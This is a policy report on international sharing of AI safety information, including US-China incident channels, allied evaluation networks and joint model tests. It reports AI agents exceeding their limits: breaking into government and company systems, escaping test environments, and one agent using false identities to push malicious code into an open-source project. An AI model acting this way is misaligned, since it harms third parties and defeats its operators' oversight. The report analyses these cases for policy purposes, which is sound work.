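# Cross-border AI research collaboration and real-time sharing of information on AI risks

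## What can be shared about AI risks, and who holds it

Cross-border sharing of information on AI risks means that governments, companies and researchers in different countries exchange safety research, test results, warnings about attackers and reports of accidents. Governments have endorsed this at a series of summits since 2023. The most recent text is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published in November. Its signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

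They say so because a company can train an AI model in one country and the model can do damage in another, while the knowledge of how it behaves stays with the company. The affected country's government may see only the damage, or not even that. In June 2026 an agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools) run by the American company OpenAI broke into a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) recounts that OpenAI knew of the breach for 30 days before it told the Australian government.

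Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, matter most here. As the field advances, a model that is a frontier model this year may no longer be one next year.

### Four kinds of information

Calls for governments to "share information on AI" usually lump together joint research, evaluation methods and results, threat intelligence, and incident notices. Different people hold them, and some become outdated much faster than others.

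Joint research is research that people or institutions in different countries plan, fund or carry out together. Examples include a co-written paper, a piece of testing software, or an experiment that two laboratories run on the same model. Signing a statement together does not count. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, where parties agree on goals and pursue them separately, from collaboration, where they do the work jointly. It classes the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which ministers from 27 nations and the EU signed, as coordination, and a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes as collaboration. Universities, company laboratories and government institutes hold the results of joint research, and any competent developer can apply them. A good method for inspecting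 or restraining a model may stay useful for years, so delaying publication by a few months does little harm.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It produces a method (the tasks, the scoring rules and the software that runs them) and a result, which can't be interpreted without knowing the test conditions. In July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute ran tests in which advanced agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, reports that the institute found unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it; the maintainer refused. The institute had left the internet open and switched off some safeguards to see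 the agents' full abilities, so "10 of 122" is not a failure rate for products on sale, but a foreign government that received only the figure could mistake it for one.

Developers hold most evaluation results. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, hold some of the rest. Britain's is the AI Security Institute. The American one is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, where "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI of any ability. Others could also use these results, for example another institute that wants to repeat a test or a health ministry deciding whether to let its hospitals use a model. Each result describes one version of one model and loses most of its usefulness when the developer replaces that version, often within months. Results are most useful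 before release, when the developer can still make changes. Test methods stay useful longer, until models can pass the test easily or the questions leak into their training data.

Research and evaluations can both be dual-use, meaning useful for military or competitive advantage as well as for safety. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it and makes the model both safer and better at its tasks. Tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon raise a different worry, because writing a realistic test requires knowledge that governments keep secret.

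Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. Its smallest unit is the indicator, a single machine-readable trace, such as a network address, that a defender's software can block automatically. A larger item might describe how a criminal group gets a chatbot to write malicious code. AI companies hold some of this information because they can see the accounts of customers who misuse their models, and security firms and state cyber agencies hold much of the rest. Anyone who defends a network can use threat intelligence if it arrives soon enough. Attackers can abandon an address as soon as it stops working, so an indicator may be useless within hours, but a description of the method behind it stays useful for longer.

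An incident notice tells another party that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. The system itself may be the source, with no attacker involved. Three American agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defined such cases in October 2026. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an occurrence in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. If an outsider hijacks the agent by planting hidden commands in a text it reads, the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. They also define a near-miss as an event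 that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

In practice a notice can be very short. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* quotes an email in which OpenAI described the matter as "a security vulnerability identified during our review", advised the responsible team to investigate, and offered a briefing and evidence. The Eurasia Review article proposes a fuller record: the agent's original assignment and tools, what it did beyond them, the evidence, how the operator detected and contained it, any effect on third parties, and the conditions under which testing resumed. The record should also separate observed behaviour from guesses about what the agent was trying to do. This fuller record is sensible for learning across companies and countries, but a victim whose server is still vulnerable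 needs the first two or three of those facts immediately and can wait for the rest.

The developer or the evaluator usually has the facts needed for a notice. The victim needs them first, then the victim's government, then other developers whose test environments may have the same weakness. These facts become less useful to the victim within days but stay useful to other developers for longer, because a flaw that let one company's agent escape may go unnoticed in another company's system for months.

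Threat intelligence and incident notices are easy to distinguish by definition but harder to tell apart when reading a server log. Around the end of September 2026, the research company Transluce reported that AI agents had tried and failed to break into a Canadian and an American government website. 444.hu's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the methods matched ones observers had earlier attributed to OpenAI, but that Transluce could not tie these attempts to the company with enough confidence. As far as a Canadian official could tell, the traces could equally have come from a foreign intelligence service, a criminal, or a developer's stray test run in California. Blocking the address would be the right response in every case, but the next step depends on the source, and the developer's own records are the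 most likely place to identify it.

### What counts as real time

Real-time sharing means delivering information fast enough to change what the recipient does. For indicators, that is minutes to hours, and for incident notices, hours to days. If a company spends six weeks on an inquiry before notifying a victim, the notice is late by this standard, even if the company sends it the day the inquiry ends.

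Most of what governments and researchers now exchange moves more slowly, and much of it should. For example, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), describes the models of 2025 using a dataset frozen on 12 February 2026. Ministers can use it to plan a budget, but it is too old to help anyone stop an intrusion. Summits take months to produce agreed texts, and a scientific paper may take as long to reach print. Such delays do not make research less useful, but they would make an indicator of an intrusion useless.

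Governments and companies that agree on "immediately" may mean different things by it. On 13 October 2026 Singapore's national security minister, K. Shanmugam, said that his country and others had asked the major AI firms to share details of incidents at once, so that governments could understand events in real time. Two days later OpenAI's Chris Lehane replied that the company contacts an affected body immediately once it is confident that it has identified something, but he named no deadline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Shanmugam wants notice at or near the first suspicion, whereas OpenAI waits until it is confident, which may be weeks later. Lehane fairly pointed out that some governments want a deep analysis first while others want to hear as soon as the company knows. Early warnings will more often be wrong, so recipients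 who ask for real-time notices have to accept some false alarms.

### How few hold it

Stanford HAI counts "notable" models, using a list that the research organisation Epoch AI curates by criteria such as technical advance, historical significance and citations. The list has 95 models for 2025. Stanford HAI counts 50 for the United States, 30 for China, 5 for South Korea, and one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. A model with authors in two countries counts for both, so the American and Chinese figures may overlap slightly, but the two countries still account for the great majority of the list.

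The models are just as concentrated by organisation. OpenAI released 19 of the 95, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, for a total of 42, followed by Anthropic with 7 and xAI with 5. Companies working alone produced 87 and universities produced one. These figures probably understate the concentration at the frontier, because "notable" is a broader category that also includes models chosen for their influence or citations.

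The same companies have become less open about what they build. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems.

This leaves everyone else only partly dependent. Unrestricted open weights, which anyone may download and run, were the second most common form of release in 2025, and a foreign institute can test such a model without asking permission. It can also pay for access to a closed model and test the version on sale. Neither route shows what happened before release: how the model behaved in training, what the developer's own tests for dangerous abilities found, or whether an agent left its test environment. For that, other states rely on what the company chooses to tell them or on what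 outsiders discover. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that when Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, and then only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

Some governments have more direct access to information from AI developers than others. The United States and Britain have arrangements to evaluate models before public release. Most states have less access than Singapore, which signed an agreement with Anthropic in October 2026 covering technical exchanges on evaluation, testing standards and incident response. That agreement gives Singapore no priority access to unreleased models, according to The Straits Times.

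### What already crosses borders

Researchers publish together across borders, including American and Chinese researchers. Some governments also exchange information on testing. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), Britain and Canada promise to share information on frontier risks and good practice in evaluation, and to explore coordinated evaluations.

Incident notices also cross borders, but the known ones went from a company to a government. B.T.'s *OpenAI advarer myndigheder om hændelser med AI-agenter* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned several governments, public authorities and universities that its agents might have behaved improperly around their websites. The company briefed Canadian officials about the attempts Transluce had found. It also reported to the EU's AI Office that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for open AI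 models.

No public source up to early December 2026 shows governments routinely sending each other notices of AI incidents. The closest arrangements all fall short of this. The American agencies' October guidance asks companies to report control incidents and near-misses voluntarily to two American bodies, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor of AI incidents, but compiles it from international news and so cannot warn anyone of an incident before the press reports it. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed its July test incidents by publishing them on 4 August. The signatories of the Paris Declaration undertake to build "early warning systems" for serious cyber and AI control incidents, but the text is not binding, as Global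 News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* points out.

Secret exchanges may fill part of the gap. Intelligence services that trust one another do not announce what they share, so the absence of public reports is only weak evidence that they share nothing. Still, when Singapore and other countries wanted faster warnings in October, they asked the companies, which suggests that they did not already have a dependable supply from Washington.

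### Who should share with whom

Some people want the United States and China, where most frontier models come from, to warn each other directly about AI risks. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) supports their case by reporting on an incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026. Others would share sensitive findings only among governments that already trust each other, building on bodies such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links AI safety institutes. A third group wants all states to exchange information, arguing that a country can be harmed without building any models. A fourth puts exchange between companies first, because companies hold the information and can act faster than ministries.

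These camps disagree on four questions: whether sharing safety research strengthens a rival, whether those who learn of an incident would report it in time, how much AI research already crosses borders and what restricts it, and what earlier hotlines and warning systems achieved.

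## The case for direct exchange between the United States and China

In the autumn of 2026, Canadian officials could not tell whether an attempted break-in came from a spy or a stray test run, but they could wait for an answer because the attempt had failed. Chinese officials who found an American AI agent in their power grid, or American officials who found a Chinese one in theirs, would be less patient. Each government already expects the other to attack its networks, so an accident would look like a deliberate attack.

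People who favour direct exchange want Washington and Beijing to warn each other about AI risks so that neither has to guess. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, made this argument in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two countries' new talks on AI should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

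The misunderstanding could start in several ways. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told the US government broadcaster VOA that she divides possible incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. Some attacks would come from people who work for neither government. If a criminal group used an American model against a Chinese bank, the developer's account records might be the quickest way to show that the customer was a criminal and not the National Security Agency.

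Both governments have reason to exchange this information even without goodwill. If a company loses control of an AI agent and the agent breaks into systems in the other country, the company's government wants the other side to know that nobody ordered the intrusion, since it could otherwise face retaliation for something it did not do. The other government wants to know what to disconnect. A message of a few lines serves both purposes without either country giving up a model, a chip or a research programme.

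Xi Jinping has also endorsed cooperation, in more general terms. According to Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), he called for deeper cooperation on AI in a speech to business leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meetings in Shenzhen in November.

Scientists made a more specific proposal two years before the governments agreed on a channel. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings that began in 2023, bring together Chinese computer scientists such as Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Western ones such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In Venice in September 2024, the participants asked states for emergency preparedness agreements, under which national AI safety authorities would work together on incident reporting, among other measures. Brookings and a security studies centre at Tsinghua have run a separate dialogue on AI and national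 security since 2019. Participants in such meetings can't commit a ministry to anything, but they can work out what the other side means by its terms while official talks are stalled, as they were for most of the time between 2024 and 2026.

### From Woodside to Mythos

The two governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023, when President Xi and President Biden met in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI between the two capitals, and the leaders authorised their officials to work on it.

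Those officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes but was soon disappointed. The Chinese delegation treated American concern about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back.

Americans who worked on the talks disagree about the reason. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks the Chinese side found loss of control abstract. He says Chinese officials were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) and did not see what an escaped super-system had to do with how China was using AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China is either uninterested in AGI or ignorant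 of its risks. He thinks Chinese laboratories trail because they lack computing power, not because anyone in Beijing planned it.

If Sullivan is right, the agents that broke into real websites in 2026 should have made a difference, because the danger is no longer abstract. But if Remler is right, Chinese officials may have already understood the danger in Geneva and preferred to bargain over chips, and they may do so again.

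Biden and Xi reached one agreement, in Lima in November 2024. The Los Angeles Times describes it as a promise to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, describes a narrower promise that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands. This is closer to what the White House announced at the time, and it would let either country use AI to sift radar data or suggest targets, as long as a person decides whether to launch. Sullivan still values the agreement as proof that the two countries could settle something about AI. He says that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and that they showed little interest.

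Their attitude changed in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. People across the industry and in government regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases and the systems of banks and hospitals. In May, just before Trump's state visit to Beijing, officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. A senior official said they had not yet settled what form it would take or how formal it would be. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, said that almost no American policymakers wanted formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

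The alarm over Mythos probably differed between Washington and Beijing. Both had to consider what would happen if the model got out of control, but Beijing also had to consider that an American company had built it. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair". An emergency line can help with the shared concern but not with the American lead.

### The September agreement in two versions

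On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The Geneva talks had broken down over export controls, which were also the subject the Chinese delegation had most wanted to discuss.

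The Chinese press told readers little about the proposal. The state news agency Xinhua mentioned AI only in the last sentence of its report on the day's trade talks, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong told reporters that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI under their mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They had already held talks on AI in Geneva, outside that mechanism. The ministry named Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent as the heads of the two sides, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

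Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet on the results. According to the fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence). They would hold the next exchange by November and have a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents". Both governments also announced that they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

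Caixin's summary of the agreement for Chinese readers has the same three elements: a channel, a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a next round in November. The two sides' accounts of what they agreed to do are therefore consistent, but their terminology differs. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence". The Chinese name is still the China-US *artificial intelligence* dialogue, and Reuters reported in September that Beijing had said only that it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence".

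The difference in wording may be trivial for the dialogue, but it matters more for a line that people will use in a hurry. A Chinese duty officer who reads "SI incident" could think a system with superhuman abilities has escaped, when it was a fairly ordinary agent that escaped from a test. The Chinese phrase, "AI-related incidents", could cover anything from an escaped agent to a forged video. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

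The two governments have also placed the AI talks in an unusual channel, under Bessent and He Lifeng, who also negotiate tariffs. It helps that the two meet often and can reach their presidents quickly, but either side could delay the AI talks to gain something in the trade talks. Washington has also set a limit on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the summit that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

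### Shenzhen, and a meeting that nobody has reported

In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. If they did, they would be sharing evaluation methods that developers can use to prevent accidents, as well as news of accidents that have already happened. He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

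Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, they promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for a stable relationship. The United States had not published an account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. A day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

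According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote that the two countries should prevent safety risks from AI and keep the technology under human control, but it did not mention military limits, Centrum.cz reports. The public evidence for the agreement is therefore one American official's recollection and one Chinese sentence consistent with it.

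Bessent's recollection also contains two different rules. A requirement to involve humans in any military decision would cover a drone's choice of a single target, but a ban on autonomy in major actions would not. Neither government has said whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at the start, a question Centrum.cz raises. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that they also haven't explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The Lima agreement covered only nuclear weapons, but it specified which decision a person had to make.

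Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, explained to VOA why the missing definition could matter in a war. China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an opponent. Without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A human would still be involved, as the presidents wished, but would mostly just approve the machine's recommendations.

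The dialogue was supposed to meet again in November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November and were settling the agenda and participants. No public report up to early December shows that the meeting took place, and neither government has announced a result. Officials may have met without saying so, or they may have postponed the session. However, Chinese ministries do publicise smaller meetings. When a working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, the Commerce Ministry announced it the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. The lack of a similar announcement about the AI talks makes a full and successful session less likely, though it does not rule one out.

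Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, they already have to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there. The G20 as a whole is unlikely to help the channel much, since Washington has asked it not to govern AI.

### What has to happen before a warning arrives

So far the two governments have publicly agreed to have a direct channel for serious incidents. Bessent has said either side should be able to send prompt warnings about its own models. Public statements do not cover who would staff the line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

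A hypothetical case shows how much this leaves unresolved. On a Saturday in 2027, while the Chinese navy is exercising near Taiwan, an American company gives an unreleased agent a set of hacking problems to solve. Because someone misconfigured the test environment, the agent reaches the open internet. It takes over an administrator's account at a water utility in a large Chinese city and deletes part of the log, but it has not touched the pumps.

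The company first has to notice the intrusion and then tell its own government. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has only October's voluntary guidance, and the company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to finish its inquiry before telling anyone. If that took 30 days, as it did before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, Washington would have nothing to send, and the utility's engineers would find the intruder on their own.

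Suppose the company calls on Saturday evening. An American official must then decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to China, but the two governments have not agreed on a threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, so this case would qualify. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, but nobody has been harmed in this case. The American proposal of September covered incidents that count as national security threats, which would leave the decision to the official's judgment.

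A threshold based on damage would delay a warning past the point when it is most useful, while one that counts every unauthorised login would produce so many warnings that the people on duty would soon stop reading them. It may work better to base the threshold on the target. Sisson similarly says that news of an incident in nuclear command systems, or in infrastructure of similar importance, should quickly reach both leaders. Such a rule would justify a message about an intrusion into a city's water supply but not one about an intrusion into a university's reading list.

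Someone in Beijing then has to answer the call on a Sunday morning. If the line runs to the offices that handle trade talks, the person who picks up may know a lot about trade but little about AI. The Chinese side will want to know whether the agent is still running and whether it has left copies of itself behind, and only a technical person who can reach the company will be able to tell them. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either within existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

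The Chinese officer also needs to know that the message is genuine. A criminal who had broken into the utility would gain a lot by forging a notice that blamed a harmless test and asked the engineers to leave the system running. A telephone call is weak proof because software can imitate voices. The usual remedies, which are effective, are to exchange encryption keys in advance and to have the recipient call back on a second line. Both require technicians from the two sides to meet before a crisis, and neither government has mentioned such a meeting.

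The first message can be short. It should give the system affected, the network addresses the agent used, the time it got in, and whether the operator has stopped it. It should also state that no government ordered the intrusion. The channel's hardest problem is that a government that had ordered the intrusion would send the same statement, so the Chinese side has to check what it can. A notice that arrives before the utility has found anything is more believable than one that follows a complaint, since a spy has no reason to report himself. It also helps if the operator says it stopped the agent at 20:40 and the traffic ends then. Neither check is proof, because an attacker can also stop at the stated time, but together they may give a minister grounds to wait a day before responding.

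It is also unclear what the minister owes in return. At a minimum, the Chinese side should acknowledge the message, ask its questions and pass on what the utility finds. It may also need to make the first contact. In this scenario, the engineers could easily spot the intruder before the company does, and the useful message would then be Beijing asking Washington whether the intruder is American. Bessent has described warnings that a country sends about its own models, but a right to ask and a duty to answer quickly may do more to prevent a misreading, because they work even when the company at fault has noticed nothing.

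Finally, both sides have now told each other things they would rather have kept secret. Beijing knows that an American laboratory has an unreleased agent that can break into a utility, and that the laboratory's test environment does not reliably contain it. Washington knows that the utility had a security flaw. Either could use the knowledge for espionage or publish it to embarrass the other. Triolo thinks that the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that its durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. They could promise to use a notice only for defence, though nobody could enforce the promise. Keeping the first message short is better protection because it discloses less.

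### How much the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that neither country wants to accept limits because the United States is ahead in AI and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Zhu Feng, who heads the School of International Studies at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year. He similarly expected summits to change nothing of substance, because the United States has not changed its decision to compete with China.

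Events since then support them. Washington tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and on 1 December the Chinese Commerce Ministry accused it of trying to suppress Chinese AI development, according to 蕭's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白*. Three days later the foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

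However, McGuire's argument is stronger against a treaty than against a telephone line. He says that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and could build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly says that the realistic aim for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Most of the seven missing steps do not require better relations. Two governments that distrust each other can still name a duty officer and exchange encryption keys. These steps do require officials with the time and instructions to carry them out, and two months after the summit there was no public sign that officials had either.

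The Chinese suspicion is deeper. Sullivan says that Chinese officials naturally see an American initiative that would limit a capability "as being a trap". The Commerce Ministry's statement of 1 December suggests that they still think they have reason for suspicion. But an incident notice would not limit any capability, and China could join the channel and keep training whatever it likes. Since most of the known incidents of 2026 involved American models, the United States would probably have more to report at first than China.

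This reply is good but incomplete. A country that reports an accident gives its rival a reason to call its models unsafe, which the rival may use in other disputes. In the CNBC interview where he praised the understanding on military AI, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. A Chinese official who heard this might hesitate to report accidents to Washington. American officials could reduce the worry by promising not to use accident notices in decisions on sanctions and export licences, but they would then give up evidence that other parts of their government want.

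Some Americans also fear a trap. According to the Los Angeles Times, China often presents itself as the weaker party in negotiations and wins concessions on that basis. The newspaper cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration, which Washington now believes put American companies at a disadvantage. Remler wants any AI diplomacy to rest on clear expectations and on American interests. For a channel of this kind, the fairly simple precaution is strict reciprocity in what each side reports. The exchanges on testing that Bessent mentioned in November are harder, because the recipient of a good test can also learn from it how to build a better model.

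The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, calls the September agreement a good first step but objects that it takes effect too late, because notices work only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two countries to talk next about what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and he thinks an idea that has become American policy is an obstacle. Kratsios's warning about global governance suggests that Washington would not welcome such a proposal. The channel may have been possible in September because it required nothing of developers before release.

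## The case for sharing only among allies

People who favour sharing only among allies want governments to exchange detailed reports on what unreleased models can do, and they see no prospect of doing so with China. Such a report might describe what a model can do to a hospital's network and include the prompts that got it to do so. A rival could learn a great deal from that, but very little about how an agent works from a warning that it has escaped from a test.

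Supporters of sharing only among allies argue that safety tests can produce information attackers could use. If British testers find a prompt that gets a chatbot to plan a cyberattack, the developer needs the exact prompt to fix the fault, but a criminal could use it until then. The testers will share it with another government only if they expect that government to keep it secret and use it for defence. Britain and the United States have exchanged intelligence since the Second World War, so they already have vetted staff, secure lines and agreed rules. Building the same confidence with a new partner takes years, and it may never happen with a rival.

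Even advocates of open evaluation accept part of this case. Canada's AI safety institute has argued for maximum transparency about the aims and methods of tests. But it would withhold sensitive test material on weapons and cyberattacks, as well as insights into jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards), according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

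Supporters also argue that a technological lead is itself a protection. Bessent, for example, called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos shows how this could work. In April 2026 the company gave a preview of the model to a small group of organisations, mostly American companies, so that they could repair their software before anyone else had a similar tool. Business Today (2026) reported that by early June the model had found more than 10,000 critical security flaws. A six-month lead over a hostile laboratory would give defenders that long to fix the flaws they have found.

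Allies benefit from the lead only if they can use the model too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April that he was excited for "the governments of all our allies to use this technology", for example to defend Ukraine and Taiwan, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*. Allies also have to make the repairs, and those that take longer to make them benefit less from the same lead. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the British government's central service for monitoring vulnerabilities has cut the time it takes to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight.

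The American government describes its work with friendly countries in similar terms. Its AI testing centre takes part in the International Network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

The two arguments can conflict. If the lead provides protection, every foreign tester with access to an unreleased model is a possible source of leaks, even in a friendly country. The American government twice acted in 2026 as if it believed this.

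### The International Network

The Network is the most visible institution of this camp. The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, and the United States became its first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither Kenya nor Singapore has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, so "allies" is a loose description.

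At first the Network had a fairly broad agenda. Delegates in San Francisco pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the name and focused on the science of measuring and evaluating AI. Britain became the coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The narrower mandate may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in, since a body that studies measurement is unlikely to move towards global governance.

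The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, when members met in Seoul in July 2026. The guide is for evaluators who work independently of the developers. It tells them to decide what they want to measure before choosing a test, to score every model by the same criteria, and to record any changes they make to a prompt to improve performance. If software grades the answers, the guide recommends comparing a sample of its grades with human grades.

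The guide's advice is sound, but it covers only part of what governments worried about in 2026. It leaves out red-team testing, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, as well as tests of agents and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The year's break-ins involved agents that did things nobody had asked for. The members have said they will pay particular attention to agents next.

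The guide is marked "OFFICIAL", the lowest of Britain's three classification levels, and anyone can download it, so Chinese evaluators can follow it as easily as Canadian ones.

### Three joint tests

The members have also published three joint tests. These were mainly meant to find out whether institutes in different countries get the same results when they test the same model and, if not, why.

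In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran a pilot test of Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B on three public benchmarks (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). On school mathematics problems, the American team measured an accuracy of 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%, although the American and Singaporean teams had given the model the same eight worked examples. When the teams compared their code and logs, they found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their software picked out the final answer in different ways. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

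The gap was wider in a reading test that included unanswerable questions. The American team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the British team at 73.3. This time the gap came from a deliberate difference in prompts, not from a mistake. The teams wanted to see how much the prompts mattered, so the Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent longer on its instructions. Only the American team ran the third benchmark, which covered fourteen languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

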